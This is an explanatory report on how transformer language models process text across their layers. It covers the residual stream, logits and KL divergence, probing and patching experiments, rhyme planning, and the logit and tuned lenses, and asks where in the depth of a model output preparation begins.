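# Functional stages across transformer depth and where output preparation begins

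## How a transformer turns text into a next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers, a dozen in small models and a hundred or so in large ones. Researchers roughly divide these layers into three stages. Early layers seem to assemble the input, middle layers to build abstract content, and late layers mostly to sharpen the prediction. It is much less clear whether there is a particular depth where the network shifts from working on the meaning of the text to preparing the next token, partly because many of the measuring tools describe the network's internal state in terms of its output tokens.

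### From text to vectors

This report concerns decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually get one token each, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and the index selects one row of the embedding matrix, a table of numbers learned in training. That row is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Gaperon, the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the vector has 4,096 entries. To represent word order, some models add a second vector for the token's position at the start, while others build relative position into the attention step described below.

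*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The embedding of "it" is the same row of the embedding table in every sentence, so it contains no information about the chicken. The network has to add any information specific to this "it" later, layer by layer.

### Inside a layer

From the embedding onward, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Later work generally takes this description from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer adds to the stream twice.

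Attention comes first, and it moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at every position up to and including "it". A scaling step and a softmax (defined below) turn the results into weights that sum to one. The model then uses these weights to sum the value vectors, and converts the result back to the width of the stream. If "chicken" gets a weight of 0.6 and "road" 0.3, most of what is added to the stream at "it" comes from "chicken". Each such computation is called an attention head, and a layer runs many of them in parallel. A mask blocks all later positions, so the model has no access to "tired" at "it", and the vector there may well carry traces of both "chicken" and "road".

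The second addition comes from the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (2,048 from 512 in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to how active the neuron is.

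Before each of these steps a normalization rescales a copy of the stream, so that attention and the MLP always receive numbers in a familiar range. The stream itself stays as it was. One layer's update is then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

where h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l. The MLP reads the stream after attention has already added to it, so the two steps run in sequence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, define a layer's contribution as whatever it added, h(l+1) − h(l). Summing over layers, the last vector is the embedding plus every contribution along the way. There is no side door, either: *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

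As layers add their outputs to the stream, it tends to get longer. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 1 turns the stream by 45 degrees, but the same addition to a stream of length 10 turns it by less than 6 degrees. Normalization discards overall length, so later layers respond mostly to the stream's direction, and a late layer must write larger vectors than an early one to have the same effect. Training can compensate, but as Csordás and colleagues note, the usual penalty on large weights works against this.

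### Why layers can be read, skipped or swapped

Vectors in the stream have the same width at every layer. The matrix that converts the final layer's vector into word scores can therefore also convert vectors from earlier layers, and the logit lens uses this to read predictions from intermediate layers. Any layer can also take any other layer's output as input, so a researcher can swap two layers, or skip one by setting h(l+1) = h(l).

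Matching widths make these operations possible, and addition makes them less destructive. Without addition, each layer's output replaces its input, so removing a layer gives the next one a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. In a transformer, the next layer still receives everything the earlier layers wrote except the removed layer's contribution. For example, suppose a toy stream with two entries starts at (1, 0), layer 1 adds (0, 2), and layer 2 adds (1, −1), for a total of (2, 1). Without layer 1, layer 2 receives the intact embedding, (1, 0), instead of (1, 2). But layer 2 computes its addition from what it receives, so there is no reason to expect it to still add (1, −1).

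Researchers often call the residual stream "linear" and use this to justify reading and editing its middle layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes that justification. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream halfway up, the final vector does not just shift by v, because every later layer recomputes its contribution through nonlinear steps. The sum-of-contributions formula also proves little, since the same formula can describe a network with no residual connections if the most recent layer gets a weight of one and all earlier layers get zero. A method that reads a middle layer as though it were the last may work, and often does to a degree, but researchers have to justify it with its results rather than the architecture.

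### Logits, entropy and KL divergence

After the last layer comes one more normalization and then the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the embedding matrix for this, transposed. The scores are called logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens, it might go like this:

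| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Rome | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| London | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. A component can therefore make "Paris" more likely by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens.

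Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all tokens and measured in bits. The distribution in the table has an entropy of 1.20 bits. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.58 bits, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.16.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution Q is from another, P: D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). In studies of depth, P is typically the model's final prediction and Q a prediction that someone has read from an earlier layer. Let P be the distribution in the table. If Q gives all three cities equal odds, the divergence is 0.38 bits. If Q has the right numbers but with Paris and Rome exchanged, it is 0.61 bits, even though P and Q now have exactly the same entropy. An intermediate layer can be as confident as the final one and still favor the wrong word, which is why papers on this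 subject often report both quantities. (The order of P and Q matters: with the equal-odds Q, the reverse divergence is 0.45 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers, in nats.)

To generate text, the model chooses a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the input and runs again. It uses the last position because only that position has access to the whole input. But the network computes a prediction at every position, and training uses all of them.

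### What training rewards at different depths

During training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that token was "Paris", the loss for the table's prediction is 0.59 bits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses.

The last layer's output vector goes only to the unembedding, because no attention step remains to carry it to another position. Training shapes it only to score the next token. A vector from a middle layer feeds the layers above it, but attention at later positions can use it too, so it also affects predictions later in the text. In a 32-layer model, later positions can use the output of layer 16 (a relative depth of 50%, counting depth as a share of the whole stack) through sixteen more layers of attention, but the output of layer 31 through only one.

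Gradients determine how training changes each weight. The gradient for the computation at position i includes a term from the loss at i and a term from the loss at every later position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider whether the later terms could lead a model to compute features that don't help at position i but help later, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, the features that best predict the next token may also help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. To distinguish these explanations, they trained models without the later terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models performed.

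The result was clear on an artificial task in which each position received a random number x. The target was usually x itself, but sometimes it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions, so a model could do better by computing the sine early and storing it for use at later positions. When the sum was the target 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, little better than the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. On natural language, small GPT-2-type models did only slightly worse with myopic training, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters and is still small by current standards. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the task matters. Models trained on path-finding problems carried plans for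 upcoming positions in the computation that preceded an output.

So the architecture tilts the last layers toward the coming word. It does not say how far down the stack the tilt extends.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

To find out, researchers either read the network's activations (the values of its internal vectors on a given input) or change them.

The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a weighted-sum predictor trained to recover some property from an activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains that property in an easily decodable form, unless the probe has learned to compute the property itself. Wu and colleagues could rule this out in their artificial task because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated, so no linear probe could compute one from the other. Their probe recovered sin(10x) after the first layer but not before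 it, so the first layer must have computed it.

The model may not use all the information that a probe can decode. For example, a probe might recover the number of letters in a word from a vector even if no later layer uses that number. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes a layer, neuron or direction, often by replacing its values with zeros or an average, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the model relied on the missing part, although some of the change may occur because later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training. A small change is harder to interpret, because other components may perform the same function.

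Patching replaces an activation with one from another run to test what that activation causes. Lincroft and colleagues, whose tool lets beginners try this in a browser, use one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another that reads "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model normally completes the second with "Rome". When they copy the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from the first run into the same layer of the second, the model answers "Paris", so that one vector is enough to change the answer. Yet the logit lens, applied to the same vector, ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third. In this example, the logit lens gives a fair idea of the vector's topic but a poor one of its effect.

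According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a first-layer vector contains hardly any information beyond which token is at its position, and by the last layer the unembedding can convert the vector directly into a prediction. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same shift from the current token to the next one. The long stretch of layers before the end is harder to classify. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model has little effect on predictions at later positions, which suggests that much of the stack mainly serves the prediction of the next token. But choosing that token can require knowledge. When a late layer promotes "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of", it may be retrieving a fact about the building or strengthening a choice that earlier layers had already made. The output is the same in both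 cases, so it can't show whether late layers still process content or only prepare the next token.

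## What it means to represent content and to prepare an output

Researchers who study human consciousness have a similar problem. In a typical experiment, they show a person the same faint image many times, then compare brain activity between trials where the person reports seeing it and trials where they don't. The difference is supposed to reflect the experience of seeing. But as Cohen (2024) explains, people who see something and have to report it are also likely to hold it in memory, categorize it and monitor their own judgment, which they can't do with an image they missed. Researchers can easily mistake this extra activity for part of the experience. Tsuchiya and colleagues argued in *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) that the need for reports had for decades biased the search for the brain basis of consciousness.

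The bias can be large. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes an experiment by Frässle and colleagues in which participants saw a grating moving left with one eye and a grating moving right with the other. People in this situation see one grating at a time, switching back and forth between the two. In one condition, participants reported the switches. In the other, they only watched, and the researchers inferred the switches from a reflexive eye movement that follows whichever grating the person sees. The frontal brain activity associated with this rivalry almost disappeared when participants only watched.

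Removing the report has its own problems. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, warn that brain scanners can miss brief activity or activity in small groups of neurons. When animals made no report, electrodes inside their brains have picked up prefrontal activity that scanners did not readily show. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, point out that people with nothing to report may also start to daydream, so the missing activity could reflect boredom. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that without a report, nobody knows what the participant experienced.

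Researchers can't remove the output from a language model. All of a model's behavior consists of tokens, as Patrick Butlin and colleagues observe in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most tokens, such as "the", aren't strictly reports of an internal state, but researchers often identify a model's internal states by the words they lead to. If a vector makes a model more likely to write "Spanish" after a Spanish passage, it may show that the model has identified the language, or it may just be part of producing the word. The difference matters for claims about AI minds because some researchers treat information that a model can report and reason with as a counterpart of what people are conscious of.

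A language model comes closest to passive viewing when it processes a prompt, because normally nobody uses its predictions before the last position. But the model was trained to make those predictions too.

### Four criteria for output preparation

Output preparation is processing that selects, sharpens or formats the next token. A content representation is information about what the text says or implies, which the model can use for more than producing that token. At least four different tests fit these definitions.

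A model has committed to a token by a given layer if it would still output that token after changes to the later computation. For example, a researcher could patch attention outputs from another prompt into the layers above layer 20. If the model still answers "Paris", it had probably committed to "Paris" by layer 20. This definition is more useful than the literal one, that the eventual token is already settled, because the input and weights fix the final probabilities before the first layer runs.

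Exclusive use means that a representation affects only the next token. To test for it, a researcher changes the representation, forces the model to produce the same next token as before, and checks whether later tokens change. Without the forcing step, the model might produce a different next token, which would become part of the input and could change later tokens on its own. The last layer's output always passes this test because it goes only to the unembedding.

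A representation is response-dependent if it changes when the required response changes but the content does not. For example, a model might have to give the capital of France as a word in one prompt and as the letter of a multiple-choice option in another. Experiments that vary the response format assume that any internal difference between such prompts comes from the response, since the fact is the same. But a new question can also change what the model extracts from the text, much as having to report can change what a person pays attention to.

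A model can represent content that its output doesn't depend on. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and then either named its language or continued it. The researchers found "Spanish" in the internal vectors about equally often in both cases. When they replaced it with "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish, so only naming the language depended on that representation.

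The unembedding has one row for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized stream. A vector is in output format for a token, such as "Paris", if it points roughly the same way as that token's row. This is a matter of degree, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The rows can therefore span the whole space, and any vector will score higher for some tokens than for others.

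### A rhyme chosen before its line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

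The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features. A feature plays the role of a neuron but is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers diagrammed which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the diagram by changing features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that, when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, an important part of the circuit was on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there. These fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which raised the score of "rabbit".

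The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem. Doing this at the newline changed the last word of the line, but doing it at any other position they tried had no effect. The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a lead-up that suited "habit" instead.

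Across 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the successes printed for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". This is only one line, but it suggests the feature represented something about the animal as well as the word.

The criteria give different answers about whether the model was preparing an output at the newline. It had not fully committed to "rabbit", because "habit" was still a candidate and the model used it when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". Exclusive use clearly fails, because the next token was "His" and the "rabbit" features affected both "like" and the end of the line. Response dependence probably holds, since the word had to rhyme, although a carrot might suggest a rabbit in any kind of text. Keeping the first line but asking for a continuation in prose would test this better. As for output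 format, "rabbit" cannot have had the highest score at the newline after the last layer, or the model would have written it immediately.

It isn't clear how common this kind of planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result for Sonnet 4.5, where replacing a planned "fight" with "light" changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light". *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering, which means adding a vector to the stream, could change the rhyme in many models.

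Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, got a more mixed result from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a linear probe at the end of the first line could decode the coming rhyme, and it did better in larger models. But when they patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The two studies may not conflict, since steering can push a model toward a rhyme through a route it doesn't normally use.

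### "Paris" as an answer and as a premise

A model has to produce "Paris" to complete "The capital of France is". When it completes "The river through the capital of France is the", it may also represent Paris, but only as an intermediate step toward producing "Seine".

Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt of the second type, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found "Texas" features and separate "say Austin" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say Austin" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

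Representing content and preparing an output were harder to separate in arithmetic. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the model correctly answered 27, but the features for 4 + 5 had two opposing effects. By default they promoted "9" as the answer, and they also fed later features that used 9 as an intermediate step. Other features, which represented the type of expression, helped determine which effect was stronger.

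A vector defined by its link to one word can also serve as a premise for answers that use other words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives its vectors from the Jacobian lens, a decoder based on the average causal effect of an activation on present and future outputs. The vector for "France" is therefore, roughly, the one that makes the model more likely to say "France" at some point. When the researchers replaced it with the "China" vector, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the right new answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

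Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation in the commentary. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities, without using France as a premise. If so, exchanging "France" and exchanging "Paris" should work about equally well at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanges of the premise took effect about 17 percent earlier than exchanges of the answer, so Nanda thinks the simpler explanation is unlikely. But in Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of exchange were about equally effective for some prompts.

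The model may also need to represent a word to avoid saying it. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment with a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France. The model was told to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction from later layers, the model was less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one.

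### Words with little content

The same comparison is harder to apply to "the". After "The Colosseum is in the middle of", the next token is quite likely to be "the", but few questions use "the" as a premise, so there is no second role to compare. The response dependence criterion still works, because a model that has to write the sentence in Russian, which has no articles, still needs the fact about the Colosseum but doesn't need "the". By this criterion, "the" is close to pure output preparation.

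The vector that produces a grammatical word such as "the" can also contain information about content, including the noun to come. For example, to write "an owl", a model needs some information about "owl" when it produces "an".

Function words also make up a large share of English text, so if a model settles on them earlier or later than on names and facts, an average over all tokens will mostly show when it settles on words like "the".

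The table applies the criteria to four cases. The entries for "rabbit" draw on the experiments above, and the others are expectations based on the definitions.

| Case | Commitment | Exclusive use | Response dependence | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" at the newline | Partial | No | Probably | Not the top score after the last layer |
| "Paris" as the answer, after the last layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
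| "Paris" as a premise for "Seine" | No | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| "The" before a noun | Often early | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by the last layer |

The exclusive-use test can misclassify a premise such as "Paris". If the model uses Paris only to find "Seine", the representation affects a single token and so counts as output preparation, even though it represents a fact about the world. Response dependence handles this case better, because the model should still represent Paris if the question is about the capital's mayor instead of its river. But response dependence also counts the planned "rabbit" as output preparation, seven words before the model writes it.

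### Boundaries between layers, directions, components and positions

Even with one criterion, we can look for a boundary in more than one place. The most familiar proposal is a boundary in depth, where layers below, say, 90% relative depth represent content and layers above it prepare the output. The distinction between "workspace" and "motor" layers in Claude is an example. This kind of proposal is also the hardest to satisfy, because most of what happens in the network has to change at about the same layer.

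A boundary between directions requires much less, because content and output preparation can be separate within the same vector at the same layer. Suppose a toy stream has two entries, one for the US state a prompt is about and one for how strongly to say "Austin". It might be (3, 0) at layer 20 and (3, 2) at layer 25. At layer 25 the model is preparing its answer, and the entry for Texas is still 3.

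One part of a network can also start narrowing down the form of an answer while another part is still computing it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, features about Jordan and a general "say a sport" pathway, triggered by the word "sport", both promoted "basketball". In arithmetic problems, the "=" sign directly promoted simple numbers as outputs, while other features computed the correct number.

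Finally, the boundary may lie between token positions. The rhyme plan was on the newline, and Lindsey and colleagues often found important information on punctuation and line breaks, including features for harmful requests on the newline after a user's message. In their diagrams, the final position usually had relevant features at every layer, while earlier positions mattered only in the lower layers. This suggests that a model often collects relevant information from earlier positions in fairly low layers and does the remaining computation at the position that produces the token.

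In Nanda's example, a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the prompt has mentioned a sport. The same layer could therefore retrieve facts at "Jordan" and prepare the word "basketball" at the end of the prompt. Averaging over positions would mix the two and might make the transition look gradual. The transition could look sharper if only the final position were measured, but that would reveal little about what the layer does elsewhere.

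## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The simplest way to look for a transition is to stop the network partway up the stack and turn whatever is in the residual stream into a prediction. Researchers call this the logit lens. For a layer l,

logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

where norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding. At the last layer this is the model's actual output. Anywhere earlier, it is the output the model would give if all the remaining layers added nothing.

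### A worked example

In a toy model without normalization, the residual stream has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. Halfway through the layers, the stream is (1, 2). Later layers add (3, −1), so it ends at (4, 1). Each token's logit is the dot product of the stream with that token's row of the unembedding matrix.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit at (1, 2) | Probability | Logit at (4, 1) | Probability |
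|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.95 |
| France | (0, 2) | 4 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.002 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.05 |

The logit lens gives "France" in the middle layers and "Paris" at the end. Two explanations would produce these same readings. The model may have been on its way to saying "France" before later layers corrected it, or the middle state may have represented the country as a premise that later layers used to find the capital.

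Softmax makes tokens compete, so a token's probability can also fall sharply while the information behind it is unchanged. The lower probability of "France" therefore doesn't show that later layers removed France from the stream. The entry that favors "France" only fell from 2 to 1. If later layers had added (3, 0) and left that entry alone, the probability of "France" would still have dropped to 0.016, because "Paris" gained so much.

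### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

The name comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used nearly the same technique a few months before. The post mostly concerns the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

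The top guesses in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers produced shallow guesses, often with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. One test passage was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers favored words like "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", they favored "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", they favored "million", and the model's final prediction was a comma instead of the correct "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually already among the leading candidates.

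GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the raw embedding roughly gives back the current token. Surprisingly, after a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. Decoding therefore did not show a switch from the current token to the next one in the middle layers, which would have been a convenient boundary between stages. The post speculated that GPT mostly works in a space of predictions from the start.

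An addendum weakened this claim. The comparison used KL divergence from the final output, but a commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, so its values for successive steps along a path can't be added together. When divergence was measured from the input instead, the jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. Input tokens also often kept ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, which is near the top of a vocabulary of 50,000.

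A lens reading at one position reveals little about what the model can still retrieve from other positions. In one example, the first sentence was about how people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, and the second began "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but at the last position the lens ranked the word low until the final few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word to copy it. That record may have stayed at the earlier position until attention retrieved it. Consistent with this, the lens still ranked "plasma" unusually high in later layers at the word's first occurrence.

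As nostalgebraist noted, the logit lens could produce garbage without any change in a network's outputs, because the network could rotate its stream at every layer and adjust the next layer to match. In the toy model, suppose the middle layer stored its two entries in the opposite order, as (2, 1). The logit lens would then give "Paris" a probability of 0.67, even though the computation had not changed. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this, though both are only tendencies and may not hold in other models. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates is the easy default. The usual penalty on large weights also favors spreading a change over many small steps.

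### Where it failed

By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the method extracted little from GPT-Neo, a later open family of models with a similar design. A variant that passed the intermediate state through the model's last layer before unembedding it helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that even this variant gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B.

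They found similar failures in BLOOM and in OPT 125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In both, the top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input seemed to vanish at once. So the input doesn't disappear quickly in all transformers, or at least the logit lens can't show that it does.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens can favor some tokens over others even when its readings look sensible. They averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text and compared these averages with those from the final layer. If the lens is unbiased, the two should match. In GPT-Neo 2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from one family, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

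Bias in the lens makes it harder to describe the layers as gradually updating a belief. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% at some layer, and the final layer gives it an average of 5%. Then one can predict, before seeing any text, that the probability of "the" will rise on average in later layers. A rational forecaster's estimates don't drift in a direction known in advance. Much of this rise would come from the lens rather than from anything the model had computed about the text.

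### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced these problems to two assumptions. First, the logit lens replaces the contributions of all later layers with zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model has come to depend on that vector, so zero is an odd substitute. Second, the logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. In Pythia 12B, the covariance between entries of the stream changed steadily with depth, and the fourth layer introduced two entries whose variance far exceeded that of all the others.

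Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A(l) and a learned bias vector b(l) for each layer:

tuned lens(h(l)) = logit lens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The bias supplies the average of what later layers add, and the matrix converts one layer's coordinates into those of the last. In the toy model, if later layers add (3, −1) on every input, a bias of (3, −1) is enough. The tuned lens then converts (1, 2) to (4, 1) and gives "Paris" at a layer where the logit lens gives "France". If the middle layer had stored its entries in the opposite order, the matrix could swap them back.

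To train the lens, the researchers froze the model and adjusted A(l) and b(l) to minimize D(final output ‖ tuned lens output), averaged over text. The target is the model's own output distribution, including its wrong predictions, rather than the true next token, so the lens isn't rewarded for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Training began from the identity matrix, which leaves the stream unchanged, and ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of lenses took under an hour to train on one eight-GPU machine.

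The same objective also trains the lens to predict the final answer, so it tends to skip intermediate steps.

The team tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. They compared the lenses by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the predictor is choosing among. If the next token in the toy example is "Paris", the logit lens has a perplexity of about 11 at the middle layer, and the final output has a perplexity of 1.05.

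The tuned lens gave much lower perplexity than the logit lens across all these families, and for Pythia and GPT-NeoX, perplexity also varied less between separately trained models. It substantially reduced the bias in GPT-Neo 2.7B. It also produced plausible continuations at much earlier layers of GPT-Neo than the logit lens, which had produced nothing readable for most of the model's depth.

A translator trained on one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with only a modest loss, though it worked worse the more the two layers' coordinates differed. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training of LLaMA. Its KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte of text higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

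### Whether the tuned lens uses what the model uses

Like any probe, the tuned lens could rely on patterns that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens's predictions, then tested whether those directions also affected the model's predictions.

A direction's influence was measured by ablating it, which meant replacing its value with the average, and calculating how far the output moved in KL divergence. The search found the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The same directions were then ablated inside the model, and the remaining layers were left to run.

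At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. The comparison showed no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. A lens relying on accidental patterns would have produced such directions.

The match was looser for directions that had almost no influence on the lens, which still influenced the model by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because the researchers ablated each direction at every token position at once. In the model, attention can carry the effects of ablation from one position to another, but the lens is applied to each position separately.

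The same direction in the residual stream could influence both the lens's and the model's predictions but change them in different ways. To test this on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the stream's values along the ten most influential directions at each layer with values from another, randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's probabilities with those in the model's, giving rare tokens less weight. The changes were more alike at later layers, as expected, since fewer layers remain to alter the result. They were also somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

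These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens depends on features that affect the model's output. They can't show whether the lens captures everything the model computes at a layer, because they measure importance only by changes in next-token probabilities. A feature that the model computes for some other purpose would look unimportant.

### How researchers use the lenses now

Both methods are now mainly reference points for newer ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents its Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe the exact relation between the two. The Jacobian lens multiplies the residual stream by a matrix before unembedding it, and the logit lens is the special case where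 that matrix is the identity.

The logit lens is still used because it needs no training. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply it to the directions in which a model's weights changed during further training, rather than to activations, hoping that the top tokens will identify a hidden behavior. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it on models that miscount the letters in a word, to find where in the network a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. It decodes the residual stream twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP.

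*The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers because early readings can be badly calibrated. It treats the results as evidence of what is decodable, not of what causes the output. This caution is sensible, but a study limited in this way can't show whether the same information was present earlier in a different form.

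The tuned lens often serves as a check on logit lens results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses the logit lens in a supplementary layer-by-layer analysis. Repeating the analysis with tuned lenses did not appear to change the results significantly, though this was a small exploratory test with one training run per lens.

Elsewhere, the choice of lens can reverse a result about when a model settles on an answer. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing. They expected prompts that Pythia 12B had learned later in training to have greater prediction depth. With the tuned lens, prediction depth correlated positively with how late a prompt was learned on all eleven tasks they reported. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of them. On one of those two, which tests whether two questions mean the same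 thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

Prediction depth is also weaker than commitment as defined in the previous section. A top guess may stay the same through ten layers because those layers keep reinforcing it, and testing this requires changing them. Prediction depth also seems to be a noisy measure of difficulty. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compared it with whether models such as Llama-3-8B answered correctly. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

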